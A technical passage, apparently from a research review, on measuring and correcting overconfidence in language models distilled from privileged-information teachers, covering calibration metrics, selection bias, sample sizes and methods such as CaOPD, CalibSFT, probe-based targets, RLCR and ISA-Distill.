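The prompt without the information should be the one the student will get in use, because the comparison prompt affects D. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* reports that a 4-billion-parameter model, continuing from attempts that had gone wrong, reached the right answer 67% of the time with the solution, 50% with nothing added and 37% with an unrelated text. The solution raised accuracy by 17 or 30 percentage points, depending on the comparison. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) also compares solutions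 with unrelated text, and cautions that this swap changes the prompt's length as well as its content.

The full protocol has six steps.

1. Collect questions that the students will not train on, each with its right answer and the information the teacher would have. Sort them into kinds by features that don't depend on any model's answers, such as "warranty question with no date of sale".
2. Ask the teacher each question 16 times with the information and 16 times without it. Average D over each kind, and put the kinds into groups with low and high dependence. Set aside the kinds that the teacher usually gets wrong even with the information, since overconfidence there has some other cause.
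3. Distil two students on the same training questions. The first student's teacher has the information. The second student, the control, learns from the same teacher without it.
4. Give both students the test questions without the information. Record their answers and all three measures of confidence.
5. For each student and group, report the number of questions, the accuracy, the mean confidence and the overconfidence gap.
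6. Compare the two students' gaps within each group, and then compare those differences between groups.

### What an overall average can hide

Suppose a student answers 1,000 questions and states 80% confidence every time.

| Group | Questions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low dependence | 800 | 95% | 0.80 | −15 |
| High dependence | 200 | 20% | 0.80 | +60 |
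| All | 1,000 | 80% | 0.80 | 0 |

Over all 1,000 questions, the gap and the expected calibration error (ECE) are both zero, but the student is overconfident by 60 points on the questions that need the missing information. The overall gap also depends on the mix of questions. If half of the questions in use needed the missing information, the same student's accuracy would fall to 57.5% and the overall gap would be 22.5 points.

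Lin and colleagues found errors cancelling like this in a real system. An agent built on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered 300 questions by looking up articles, and after each step it stated its chance of getting the final answer right. The ECE over all steps was 0.125, but the agent's confidence was 16.6 points below its success rate at the first step and 32.0 points above it at the sixth. When they corrected the confidence figures for all steps together, the overall ECE fell to 0.028, but it was still 0.260 at the worst of the steps with enough data.

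### Questions chosen because a model failed

Defining the dependent questions as those the teacher gets wrong without the information makes even a calibrated student look overconfident.

Suppose a test has 300 questions. On 200 of them, the student and the uninformed teacher each have an 80% chance of being right, and on the other 100 they each have a 20% chance. Neither can tell the two kinds apart. The student is right on 160 + 20 = 180 questions, or 60%, and it states 60% confidence on every question, so it is calibrated.

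The uninformed teacher misses 40 of the easier questions and 80 of the harder ones. If the two models' errors are otherwise independent, the student gets 32 of those 40 and 16 of those 80 right, which is 48 out of 120, or 40%. Its confidence is still 60%, so it looks overconfident by 20 points on these questions, even though its average confidence matches its accuracy across all 300. On the 180 questions that the teacher got right, it looks underconfident by 13 points.

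Grouping single questions by D can cause the same problem. Without the database, the pump teacher's best answer is always "yes". If it always gives that answer, D is close to 0 for pumps under warranty, where "yes" is right, and close to 1 for pumps with expired warranties, where "yes" is wrong. The high-dependence group then contains only pumps with expired warranties, and a calibrated student that answers "yes, 60% sure" is wrong about all of them. Averaging D over all warranty questions without a date avoids this, because the group then includes both kinds of pump.

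Weather and economic forecasters know this problem as the forecaster's dilemma. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated 10,000 cases with two forecasters. The first made the best possible use of the evidence, and the second used the same evidence but added 2.5 to every forecast. Over all cases, the first had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the second 6.96. But among the cases where the outcome was in the highest 5%, the second looked better, with an error of 1.61 compared with 2.12 for the first.

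Lerch and colleagues conclude that one can safely group cases by the forecast but not by the outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the same advice and adds that grouping by outcome rewards forecasters who exaggerate. For a student, the forecast is its confidence and the outcome is whether it was right. The uninformed teacher's failure is related to the student's outcome, though distinct from it, because both models tend to fail on hard questions.

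The agent that Lin and colleagues tested shows how easily this happens. It was underconfident at the first step when its steps were grouped by number, but overconfident in the first quarter when they were grouped by the fraction of the run completed. That fraction depends on the run's length, which nobody could have known at the first step. Only long runs have a step that falls in the first quarter, and long runs mostly failed. The agent succeeded in 77% of its three-step runs but in only 13% of those that reached the six-step limit.

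Some question sets already have this bias. Kim and colleagues chose their 100 mathematics problems by the model's success rate. This suited their purpose, but a student of that model would probably look more overconfident on these problems than on a random sample. *GRACE* (2025), a calibration test, uses questions that were revised until models found them hard.

Selection may also help explain a pattern in *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), which found that reasoning models were well calibrated on two older tests, ARC-Challenge and MMLU, but overconfident on harder ones such as GPQA and SimpleQA, where their confidence was typically above 85%. If a test's makers keep the questions that current models get wrong, some overconfidence on it is to be expected.

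### The control student

Sometimes no feature known beforehand identifies the questions where the teacher needed extra information, so researchers have to find them by looking at which questions a model fails. They can then use a control student to measure how large a gap this selection produces by itself. Zhang, Chow and colleagues used such a control to study accuracy.

Suppose the two students have these overconfidence gaps, in points.

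| Group | Student of the informed teacher | Control student | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low dependence | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| High dependence | 45 | 20 | 25 |

The difference of differences is (45 − 20) − (5 − 3) = 23 points. The missing information can't explain all of the 45-point gap, because the control has a gap of 20 points on the same questions. Those 20 points must come from the selection, from habits the model already had or from distillation in general.

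Subtracting the low-dependence difference removes any effect of the informed teacher's prompt on confidence that is common to all questions. If the prompt ended in "Confidence: 1.0" and the student copied that figure everywhere, its gap would rise in both groups, and the subtraction would cancel the shared increase. This is appropriate for measuring what the missing information caused, but the copied figure also harms users, so the 25 points matter too.

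The 25 points could be entirely extra confidence, or 10 points of extra confidence and 15 of lost accuracy. Splitting them is useful because the two cases call for different remedies. If both students state nearly 100% confidence on everything, the comparison can only detect differences in accuracy.

A control does not cancel the selection exactly if it resembles the uninformed teacher more than the other student does. If the control in the 300-question example has learned to give exactly the teacher's answers, it gets all 120 questions the teacher missed wrong and has a gap of 60 points on them. Another student that has the same overall accuracy but makes some different mistakes has a gap of 20 points on those questions. It would appear 40 points less overconfident than the control, although both are calibrated over the whole test.

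One way to reduce this problem is to find the hard questions with a third model that neither student learned from. Another is to train both students on the same answers but give them different confidence figures, as in the experiment proposed above for separating the causes of overconfidence. The students should then make similar mistakes.

### Calibration within groups

Reporting a gap for each group is a simple version of a stronger requirement called multicalibration, which asks a model to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. For each group g and each confidence level c, it requires

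P(right | confidence = c, question in g) = c

*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that could be calibrated overall while being underconfident about US state capitals and overconfident about citations in functional analysis. The groups of questions may overlap, so one warranty question can count towards "no date of sale", "written in Spanish" and "industrial pumps".

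Checking every confidence level in every group takes many questions, because each group must be split into confidence bins. Measuring the mean gap between confidence and accuracy in each group takes far fewer, and it shows whether the student is overconfident or underconfident on average. However, it can miss errors that cancel within a group.

We can expect a student to be calibrated only within groups that it could recognise. For example, it can tell which messages don't mention a date of sale, but not which pumps are out of warranty. Johnson and colleagues point out that a model can ignore part of its input and still be calibrated, as long as its probabilities are right on average for the inputs it treats alike. Their method of predicting pairs of answers can estimate how much such a model is missing. A large calibration gap in a group that the student overlooks is still useful to know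 about, because better training might teach the student to recognise that group.

When no obvious feature defines recognisable groups, a tester can measure D on a separate set of questions, train a small classifier to predict it from the wording alone, and group the test questions by predicted dependence. The student can see everything the classifier uses, so a student whose confidence equals its chance of being right given the question will have a gap of zero in every group, apart from sampling error.

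In a related evaluation, *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports calibration gaps by type of question and includes questions whose answers nobody could know. Models treated their answers to these questions as guesses and tended to state 25% confidence, even when they were right far more often. The best-calibrated models were slightly underconfident on them, so a missing fact does not have to lead to overconfidence if a model detects that it is missing. The test does not compare students trained by different teachers.

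*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* comes closer because it tests distilled students. It groups 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, by how much two measures of the source model's confidence disagreed. One was a probe's estimate of the model's chance of being right, and the other was the frequency of the model's answers. Within each group, it compares each student's confidence with that student's own accuracy. Because the groups are based on disagreement between the two measures, they don't show which questions a teacher needed a document to answer.

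### Which answers and which confidence

The test should include all three measures of confidence, because the pump student that copied whole replies had calibrated token probabilities but stated 98% confidence every time. If a student's token probabilities are calibrated but its stated confidence is not, the student has information about its own accuracy that its words don't convey. If both are too high, changing how the student words its confidence will not be enough.

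The test should also include both greedy and sampled answers. A greedy answer takes the most probable token at each step, while a sampled answer draws tokens at random from the student's probabilities. The same pump student was more overconfident with sampled answers, so developers should give most weight to the setting their users will have. In either case, token probability and stated confidence should refer to the marked answer.

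Measuring confidence by answer frequency can make a student look overconfident. Suppose a student gives two answers equal probability, and each is right half the time. In ten samples, the more common answer will make up 62% of the total on average, because the samples usually split unevenly. If the tester picks the more common answer and uses its share as the student's confidence, a calibrated student appears overconfident by 12 points. With 100 samples the error is 4 points. The tester can avoid this error by taking the greedy answer and counting how often it occurs in a separate set of samples.

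Testers should also report how often each student declined to answer or gave no readable confidence figure. A student that declines the hardest questions will look better when scored only on the rest, and the two students may decline different questions.

### What the scores leave out

Two testers can get different ECEs from the same answers if they use different numbers of bins. Suppose a student gives half of its answers with confidence 0.85 and is right on 75% of them, and gives the other half with confidence 0.95 and is right on all of them. With ten equal bins, the ECE is 0.075. With five, all the answers fall into one bin, where the overconfidence and underconfidence partly cancel, and the ECE is 0.025.

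ECE is also too high in small samples. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that it is positive even for a perfectly calibrated model, because chance makes the accuracy in each bin differ from the confidence, and ECE counts every difference as error. A perfectly calibrated student whose answers are spread evenly over ten bins has an expected ECE of about 0.10 with 100 questions and 0.03 with 1,000. A student will therefore tend to look worse calibrated on a small group of questions than on a large one. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the number of bins that minimizes bias grows with the number of questions.

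Simulation gives a fairer standard of comparison. Lin and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated agent with the same number of answers at each step as their real agent. The simulated agent's ECE at the worst step was typically 2.2 times its overall ECE, and sometimes five times. The ratio for the real agent's stated confidence was 2.3, which did not indicate a problem, but the signed gap showed that the agent moved from underconfidence to overconfidence.

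The student that always stated 80% had an ECE of zero, as does any model that always states its overall accuracy. The Brier score penalises a student for failing to separate right answers from wrong ones, but it combines this with calibration in a single number. For example, two very different students that are each right 60% of the time can both have a Brier score of 0.24. The first states 60% on every answer, so it is calibrated but doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The second states 100% on half of its answers, of which 80% are right, and 60% on the other half, of which 40% are right. It separates its answers quite well but is 20 points overconfident on both halves.

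The Brier score also depends on how hard the questions are. A calibrated student that is always 90% sure scores 0.09, and one that is always 50% sure scores 0.25. A worse score in the high-dependence group therefore does not by itself show overconfidence.

The two measures of discrimination, AUROC and strict pairwise ranking, differ only in the credit they give for ties:

AUROC = strict pairwise ranking + half the share of tied pairs

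Zhang and colleagues chose the strict version because a student that always states 1.0 scores 0 on it, compared with 0.5 on AUROC. But a student that states random figures scores about 0.5 on both measures, and its confidence is just as useless. The strict version can also penalise a student for rounding its figures. Reporting AUROC with the share of ties is best.

Discrimination should also be reported by group. Suppose the student in the 1,000-question example stated 81% on the low-dependence questions and 80% on the others. Its AUROC would be 0.875 over all questions, which looks excellent, but only 0.5 within each group. The student would have separated the harder questions from the easier ones, but with a difference in confidence of only one percentage point.

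A student's calibration gap can shrink without the student getting better at noticing its mistakes. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), models estimated whether a change to a program would work. When the prompt told them to look for faults, they became less confident and better calibrated. But GPT's confidence fell by nearly the same amount whether the change worked or failed, so GPT was no better at telling the two apart. Rescaling the original estimates gave even better calibration, with an ECE of 0.01.

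### How many questions

The table gives approximate 95% margins of error for students that are right about 60% of the time. These margins apply when each student's confidence varies little and only one of the two students is right on a quarter of the questions.

| Quantity | 100 questions per group | 1,000 questions per group |
|---|---|---|
| One student's gap in one group | ±10 points | ±3 points |
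| Difference between two students' gaps in one group | ±10 points | ±3 points |
| Difference of differences between two groups | ±14 points | ±4 points |

With 100 questions per group, the 23-point difference of differences in the earlier example would be clear, but a 10-point one could easily be due to chance. Detecting an effect as small as 5 points would take about 1,000 questions per group.

Adding new questions narrows the margin more than sampling extra answers to the same questions. If the 60% accuracy comes from the mix of easier and harder questions described above, ten sampled answers to each of 100 questions give a margin of about 6 points, compared with 3 points for single answers to 1,000 questions. If the margin is calculated by resampling the data, each draw should therefore take a whole question, with all of both students' answers to it.

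These margins account only for variation from the choice of test questions. Two students trained in the same way can also differ by chance, so each kind of student needs several training runs. Zhang, Chow and colleagues used three or more runs for their main comparisons and calculated the variation between runs separately.

### Where to find the questions

Private documents, such as a factory's maintenance records, give the clearest case of a missing fact. If the records have never been public, the tester knows, before asking any model, that the answer requires them. The answers should also be hard to guess. If nearly every pump passed its last inspection, a student can be right, and justifiably confident, without seeing the record.

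Questions about events after the training cutoff, such as Shenfeld and colleagues' questions about disasters in 2025, work in a similar way and are easier to share. The relevant cutoff is the date of the newest text in the student's training, including anything the teacher wrote. Such questions tend to contain recent dates, so a student may learn to give low confidence whenever it sees one. That would be sensible, but it wouldn't show that the student also gives low confidence on older facts it doesn't know.

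Short factual tests cover a wider range. TriviaQA comes with supporting documents, so a tester can ask each question with and without them. The model will know some of the answers without the documents, so the test includes questions in the same style with low and high dependence on them. The data need cleaning first. When *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the documents and merged repeated entries, 17,944 rows became 9,961 questions. Counting the repeats as separate questions would have made the margins of error look too small.

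A test of missing computation needs problems that a model can solve only by reasoning at length. Zhang, Chow and colleagues sorted problems by how many of four direct attempts Qwen3-1.7B got right. On the problems where all four failed, the model was right 62% of the time when it could think first. Because these problems are selected using the model's own failures, a calibration test on them needs a control student. It also needs fresh attempts to measure accuracy without thinking, because the model will fail all four attempts one time in sixteen on a problem it solves half the time.

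Developers who do their own distillation can also withhold some of the facts. They choose half of the documents at random, distil the student on questions about those, and test it on questions about both halves. Because the choice is random, the withheld facts are no harder on average than the others, and the grouping does not depend on which questions any model gets wrong. If the student is right on 90% of the questions about the half used in distillation and 10% of those about the withheld half, but states 95% confidence on both, it has learned the facts without learning which ones it knows.

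## How can the student's confidence be corrected?

The pump student writes "98% sure" because its training texts contain that phrase. The most direct correction is to replace the figure in those texts with a better one. Several methods do this, and they get the new figure from different sources.

### The student's own success rate

Zhang and colleagues propose calibration-aware on-policy distillation (CaOPD), which trains the student to state its success rate when it lacks the privileged information. CaOPD adds three steps to SDFT or SDPO.

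1. The student answers each training question several times, and an automatic checker marks the answers. If three of eight are right, the success rate is 0.375.
2. The student writes a reply to train on, and the developer replaces the confidence figure in it with 0.375.
3. The developer also writes 0.375 over the confidence figure in the teacher's prompt, which in SDFT is usually 1.0.

Teacher and student then score the revised reply, and training continues as usual. The teacher still sees the whole solution, so it can improve the student's answers. If the teacher copies the confidence figure from its prompt, that figure is now accurate for the student. The student repeats the first step throughout training, so the figure rises as the student improves.

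| Test and model | Method | Accuracy without and with CaOPD | ECE without and with CaOPD | Gap with CaOPD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, Qwen3-8B | SDFT | 49.1%, 50.0% | 0.486, 0.266 | −11.8 |
| | SDPO | 80.6%, 80.3% | 0.157, 0.141 | −3.3 |
| Chemistry, Olmo-3-7B | SDFT | 45.2%, 44.8% | 0.429, 0.176 | 8.1 |
| | SDPO | 63.0%, 64.0% | 0.286, 0.241 | 22.7 |
| Tool use, Qwen3-8B | SDFT | 67.6%, 70.6% | 0.321, 0.228 | −0.7 |
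| | SDPO | 66.2%, 70.9% | 0.298, 0.133 | −5.7 |
| Tool use, Olmo-3-7B | SDFT | 67.6%, 72.1% | 0.304, 0.177 | 17.0 |
| | SDPO | 68.0%, 67.6% | 0.314, 0.180 | 11.0 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) fell and discrimination improved in all eight comparisons, and accuracy never dropped by more than half a point. The largest gain in discrimination was for Qwen3-8B on tool use with SDFT, where strict pairwise ranking rose from 0.085 to 0.555.

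The correction can overshoot. With SDFT, Qwen3-8B had a mean confidence of 0.382 on chemistry, which was 12 points too low. One possible reason is that the students sampled their answers at a temperature of 1.0 in training and 0.6 in testing, which made the answers more varied in training. The pump student is right 8 points less often when it samples its answers than when it always gives the likelier one, so a success rate measured with sampling would be too low for a student that always gives the likelier answer. The temperature difference can't explain the results for Olmo, which remained overconfident by 8 to 23 points.

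A small gap can also result from large errors in opposite directions that cancel out. On tool use with SDFT, Qwen3-8B's gap was only −0.7 points, but its ECE was 0.228. Its Brier score was 0.242, worse than the 0.208 it would have scored by stating its overall accuracy every time. Only one of the four SDFT students beat this baseline, while all four SDPO students did.

Eight attempts per question seemed to be enough to correct the student's overconfidence. With four or fewer, the student stayed overconfident, although its accuracy was unaffected. A single attempt gives a target of 0 or 1, and a student trained on such targets learns to write 0 or 1 instead of a figure in between. Even with eight attempts, the measured success rate is noisy, with a standard error of 18 percentage points for a student that is right half the time.

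SDPO already samples several replies to each question, so CaOPD adds almost no computation to it. SDFT normally needs one reply per question, and CaOPD adds eight more. Neither version requires extra computation once the student is in use.

### Checkers and unfamiliar tasks

CaOPD trains the student to predict how often the checker will accept its answers. In the Bible verse example, the CaOPD student also added optional settings to the call, this time naming the New International Version, and stated a confidence of 0.10. The checker rejected this call too. Training with a strict checker can therefore lead a student to state low confidence in good answers.

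For tasks without a checker, Zhang and colleagues have the teacher write a reference answer with access to the privileged information. The student's confidence target is the share of its answers that match this reference. A majority vote among the student's own answers would miss a mistake repeated in all eight, because the vote would be unanimous, whereas agreement with the teacher would be zero.

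This variant worked nearly as well for Qwen3-8B with SDFT. ECE was 0.271 on chemistry and 0.240 on tool use, compared with 0.266 and 0.228 with a checker. The variant depends on the teacher being right and on the comparison recognising equivalent answers. On tool use, another language model had to judge whether two differently written calls meant the same thing.

The correction carried over unevenly to tasks the student had not trained for. After CaOPD training on tool use, Qwen3-8B's mean stated confidence on chemistry was 0.334, and its accuracy was 44.3%. Its mean stated confidence on tool use was 0.699, so it had not simply memorised one confidence level. Its ECE on chemistry was still high at 0.358, but well below the uncorrected student's 0.599. Training on chemistry improved calibration on tool use only slightly, with an ECE of 0.307 compared with the original model's 0.324. Mean stated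 confidence on tool use was then 0.954, while accuracy was 64.7%.

CaOPD also helped in the second round of training, on a new task. Qwen3-8B's strict pairwise ranking on tool use was 0.510, compared with zero under SDFT alone. But Olmo's confidence on tool use dropped to 0.427 while its accuracy was 67.6%, so it was underconfident by 25 points.

Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a system in which small corrected students answer easy questions and pass the rest to a larger model. Their smallest student, with 0.6 billion parameters, was correct about 58% of the time and stated a confidence of roughly 0.3. That is more useful than the 1.0 it stated without CaOPD, but with a threshold of 0.5, for example, it would send the larger model many questions it could have answered itself.

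### A figure for each answer

CaOPD's target is a success rate for the question, so it is the same whichever answer the student gives. A student that samples its answers is right 59.6% of the time for a pump under warranty and 40.4% of the time for one out of warranty. Averaged over all pumps, the target is 51.8% after either answer. This equals the student's overall accuracy, so the student's overconfidence gap is zero. But the target does not reflect that a "yes" is right 59.6% of the time and a "no" only 40.4%.

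*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* describes a compromise called CalibSFT. If q is the question's success rate and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the target for that answer is

0.5 q + 0.5 z

On a question that the model gets right 60% of the time, right answers get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones get 0.3, so the average is still 0.6. For the pump student, the average target is 55.7% after a "yes" and 46.1% after a "no", about halfway between CaOPD's figures and the correct ones. Using z alone would make both averages correct, but the student would learn to write only "100%" or "0%".

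The researchers estimated success rates from 50 attempts per question and trained Qwen3-8B on an equal number of replies for each target value. Without this balancing, 61% of the targets would have been exactly 0 or 1. On mathematics, ECE fell from 0.344 to 0.142 and AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.80. On general questions outside the training domain, the student became less overconfident, with ECE falling from 0.469 to 0.255, but it did not get better at recognising its mistakes, as AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61.

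### Reading confidence from the student's internal state

A model's internal activations can contain better information about its accuracy than the confidence it states. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* uses that information to produce training targets.

1. Qwen3-14B answered questions from TriviaQA, and another model marked the answers.
2. The researchers trained a probe to predict whether an answer was right from the model's activations just before it gave the answer. The probe was a simple logistic regression.
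3. Qwen3-14B wrote 20 new replies to each training question. The researchers replaced every confidence figure in these replies with the probe's estimate and used another model to discard replies whose wording no longer fitted the figure.
4. They fine-tuned the base version of the model on 10,000 of the remaining replies.

The finished student states its confidence in the ordinary way, without the probe. The researchers also trained students on other figures and tested all the students on TriviaQA and three other sets of factual questions.

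| Confidence figure in the training replies | ECE on TriviaQA | ECE on other tests | AUROC on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| The model's own statements | 0.159 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Answer frequency | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| Success rate on the question | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Probe's estimate for each reply | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Probe's average for the question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

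All the students had nearly the same accuracy, so the differences come from the confidence figures. Answer frequency did worse partly because a model can give varied answers to questions it often gets right. On the 13% of questions where answer frequency was far below the probe's average, it understated accuracy by 38 points, and the student trained on it made the same error.

The success rate, which is also CaOPD's target, produced a worse student than the probe did. This result is more surprising, because the success rate was the more accurate estimate of how often the model got each training question right. The researchers explain that the student can learn to reproduce the probe's estimates because the probe uses only information in the model's own activations. The success rate also varies for reasons that the activations don't reveal. The student can only memorise that part of the variation,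 which doesn't help with new questions.

To test this, two students were trained on labels that mixed the two kinds. One student's labels had the success rates' values, reassigned to rank the replies in the probe's order. The other's had the probe's values, reassigned to rank the replies in the success rates' order. On the other tests, the first student's ECE was 0.145 and the second's was 0.233. So the probe helped mainly by ranking the replies in a way that the student could learn. Most of the benefit came from questions that the model almost never answers correctly.

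When the teacher is better informed than the student, the probe must read the student's activations, not the teacher's. The success rate on a particular pump depends on its date of sale, which the student isn't given. The student's activations therefore don't contain the date, and a probe that reads them has to learn the average success rate over pumps. Brown and Russell used a probe on the teacher's activations, which worked well for a teacher without privileged information. But if the teacher has just read the sales record, its activations can reveal whether the pump is under warranty, and the probe's estimate would be as confident as the teacher's.

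The probe has limitations. Its confidence averaged 0.67 on multiple-choice questions where Qwen3-14B gave the same wrong answer however the options were ordered. The probe was also poor at choosing among several answers to one question, so it mainly indicates which questions a model can answer. On mathematics, it still ranked answers usefully, but its confidence scores were no longer calibrated. The method also needs access to the model's activations during training, so it cannot be used on models available only through a text interface. None of the students had a teacher with privileged information.

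### Rewarding accurate confidence

Reinforcement learning can correct confidence without giving the student a figure to copy. RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives each reply the reward

z − (c − z)²

where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at 0.9 confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one earns −0.81. If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when c equals p, where it is p². The student therefore gains both from being right more often and from stating its confidence accurately.

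A pump student that always says "yes" earns an average reward of 0.36 if it states 59.6% confidence, but only 0.21 if it states 98%. The reward depends on each answer, so the student can also learn to be less confident after a "no".

CAR is a calibration-aware reward from *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan and colleagues' study of confidence in models that use tools. Zhang and colleagues compared both rewards with their own method, CaOPD, using SDPO as its base. They ran all the training themselves and adapted CAR to the RLCR set-up. The table gives accuracy followed by ECE.

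| Test and model | RLCR | CAR | CaOPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, Qwen3-8B | 65.8%, 0.143 | 61.6%, 0.151 | 80.3%, 0.141 |
| Chemistry, Olmo-3-7B | 53.4%, 0.229 | 50.8%, 0.243 | 64.0%, 0.241 |
| Tool use, Qwen3-8B | 61.9%, 0.175 | 60.2%, 0.181 | 70.9%, 0.133 |
| Tool use, Olmo-3-7B | 60.6%, 0.214 | 58.4%, 0.230 | 67.6%, 0.180 |

CaOPD was the most accurate in all four cases. It also had the lowest ECE in three of them, though its lead for Qwen3-8B on chemistry was tiny. For Olmo on chemistry, RLCR had a lower ECE. Part of the difference in accuracy is unrelated to calibration, because SDPO's teacher is given successful attempts, while the reward-based methods have no informed teacher. GRPO, which rewards only right answers, is a fairer comparison for RLCR. RLCR was 4 to 9 points less accurate than GRPO but had a lower ECE in all four cases.

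Zhang and colleagues call this loss a "capability tax" on rewards for calibration. Another test suggests it is avoidable. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Qwen3-8B trained on mathematics with RLCR scored 65.3% with an ECE of 0.145, compared with 64.2% and 0.315 when only right answers were rewarded. On general questions, accuracy was equal and ECE was 0.312 instead of 0.515. The tasks and training set-up differ from those of Zhang and colleagues, so it isn't clear which difference removed the loss.

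Training with rewards is less effective for a student that writes the same high figure every time. The student can learn only from figures that it writes, and the push towards each figure is proportional to how often it appears. Suppose the pump student says "yes" and writes "98%" in 99% of its replies and "60%" in the other 1%. The expected push towards "60%" is then about 25 times weaker than if it wrote each figure half the time. Before such training, three ordinary models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their replies.

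CalibSFT is meant to solve this by spreading out the student's confidence figures before reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B trained with CalibSFT and then RLCR had an ECE of 0.086 on mathematics and 0.182 on general questions, compared with 0.145 and 0.312 for RLCR alone. Accuracy was about 2 points higher on both. CalibSFT also lowered ECE for the four other confidence rewards in the study. A student distilled from an informed teacher may well start with even less varied figures, so CalibSFT could matter more for it, but the study did not include such students.

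### Detecting a missing fact

A student that correctly states 60% confidence may be missing a fact, or the outcome may be a matter of chance. Looking something up or asking the customer helps only in the first case. The pair method of Johnson and colleagues, introduced above, can distinguish the two cases because it measures what a model doesn't know.

In the pump example, a first A from the teacher makes it likely that the pump is one for which the teacher favours A. The student's probability for a second A therefore rises from 0.596 to

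(0.6 × 0.98² + 0.4 × 0.02²) / 0.596 = 0.967

The jump shows that the teacher has information the student lacks. If two people guess how a fair coin will land, the first guess does not help predict the second, so the probability would not change.

The ratio of the two probabilities measures how much the student knows about the teacher's answers. It is 0.596/0.967, or 0.62, for the pump, and 1 for the coin. If a model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, 1 minus this ratio is an upper limit on the chance that the teacher would never give that answer. If the database had no errors and the teacher were always certain, the ratio for a "yes" would be 0.6 and the limit would be 0.4, which is exactly the share of pumps for which the teacher would never say yes.

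The ratio also works when an answer can be worded in many ways, which makes ordinary token probability hard to interpret. Johnson and colleagues trained a small model on true statements about the digits of π, such as "That's an even number". When asked about the 2,506th digit, which it had not learned, the model gave a probability of 0.002 to one statement that the digit was seven. The probability could have been low because there were many other ways to answer. When the model saw the same statement as though an expert had written it, the probability rose about tenfold. The ratio of the first probability to the second was 0.09, which correctly marked the statement as a guess. Filtering answers by how far the ratio was from 1 left no more false statements than other common methods did. However, the model's predictions were not perfectly calibrated, and malformed answers sometimes had ratios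 in the thousands.

In a further experiment by Johnson and colleagues, the teacher has privileged information. An agent has to reach a goal on the far side of a frozen lake, where one patch of ice is unsafe. The teacher, an expert, always knows where the patch is and avoids it, but the model sees it only half the time. A plain imitator would cross the lake at random when it can't see the patch. Johnson and colleagues trained their model on pairs of expert paths and let it use only paths with a ratio within 0.05 of 1. The model took shortcuts across the ice, as the expert did, when it could see the patch, and went around the lake when it couldn't. They present this as a proof of concept and show example paths but no failure rates.

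The two answers in each pair must share the same hidden information, as when both expert paths in a pair avoided the same unsafe patch. If the help desk paired answers about two different pumps, a first "yes" would leave the probability of a second "yes" at 0.596, and the model would seem to be missing no information. The answers must also be independent once the hidden information is fixed. If the second answer copies the first, pure chance, such as the result of a coin toss, will look like missing information.

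Johnson and colleagues note that paired answers may not be available for every dataset. If the teacher is a language model, the developer can easily get them by sampling it twice with the same document in its prompt. This roughly doubles the computation needed for the teacher's answers. The method does not by itself change the student's stated confidence, but a developer could use the ratio to decide when the student should ask for the date of sale.

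### Telling the teacher less

Another approach is to reduce the teacher's information advantage. In the SDPO experiments of Kim, Luo and colleagues, students lost less accuracy when the teacher saw a solution without its reasoning. AR-OPD, a more selective method from Sun and colleagues, starts with a partly informed teacher's guidance and adjusts it using a fully informed teacher. This is meant to stop the student from imitating steps that its own input doesn't support.

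If only the stated confidence is wrong, the developer could hide the document from the teacher while it scores the confidence figure, but still let the teacher use it to correct the student's answers. This would work well with a calibrated teacher, which would favour "60%" after the pump student's "yes". But Qwen3-8B was already overconfident by 59 points on chemistry without any extra information. Hiding the document from such a teacher would remove only the overconfidence that the document caused.

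### Training the student to look for evidence

If the student can search or ask questions once deployed, it may be better to teach it to find the facts it lacks. An informed teacher tends to discourage this, as Sun and colleagues found when they showed a teacher the fact the student was searching for. Their method, ISA-Distill, changes the teacher's guidance based on what the student can recall.

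Before each step, the method picks a fact that the student's next action depends on. The student tries to state this fact 32 times without searching, and the method uses the probabilities of its words to estimate k, how likely the student is to know the fact. The teacher then scores the student's action twice, once with the fact in its prompt and once with only a question about the fact and an instruction to look for evidence. The method weights the first score by k and the second by 1 − k, and uses the result to adjust the student's reward for its final answer.

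For the pump's date of sale, k would be close to zero, so the teacher's advice would come almost entirely from the prompt that encourages searching. For a well-known fact, k would be high, so the student would learn to use its existing knowledge.

Sun and colleagues compared this with EviSD, a similar method that always shows the teacher the supporting evidence. Average accuracy over seven question-answering tests rose from 42.6% to 43.9% with a 3-billion-parameter student and from 47.2% to 48.0% with a 7-billion-parameter one. The larger student searched 7% less on questions that needed one fact and 3% more on questions that needed several, which is the desired pattern. Each training step took about 4% longer.

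The weighting of the two prompts seems to matter. In the smaller student, using only the prompt that encourages searching gave 43.3% accuracy with an average of 2.97 searches per question, almost the maximum of three, compared with 2.22 for ISA-Distill. A fixed mixture, with weights close to the training averages, gave only 41.3% accuracy.

One example shows how a student can search again instead of stating a guess as fact. Two 7-billion-parameter students were asked where the singer Donna Summer died, and each one's first search returned only the place of her funeral. The EviSD student claimed without evidence that she had died in a Miami hospital. The ISA-Distill student noted that the place of death was missing, searched again and found that she had died in Naples.

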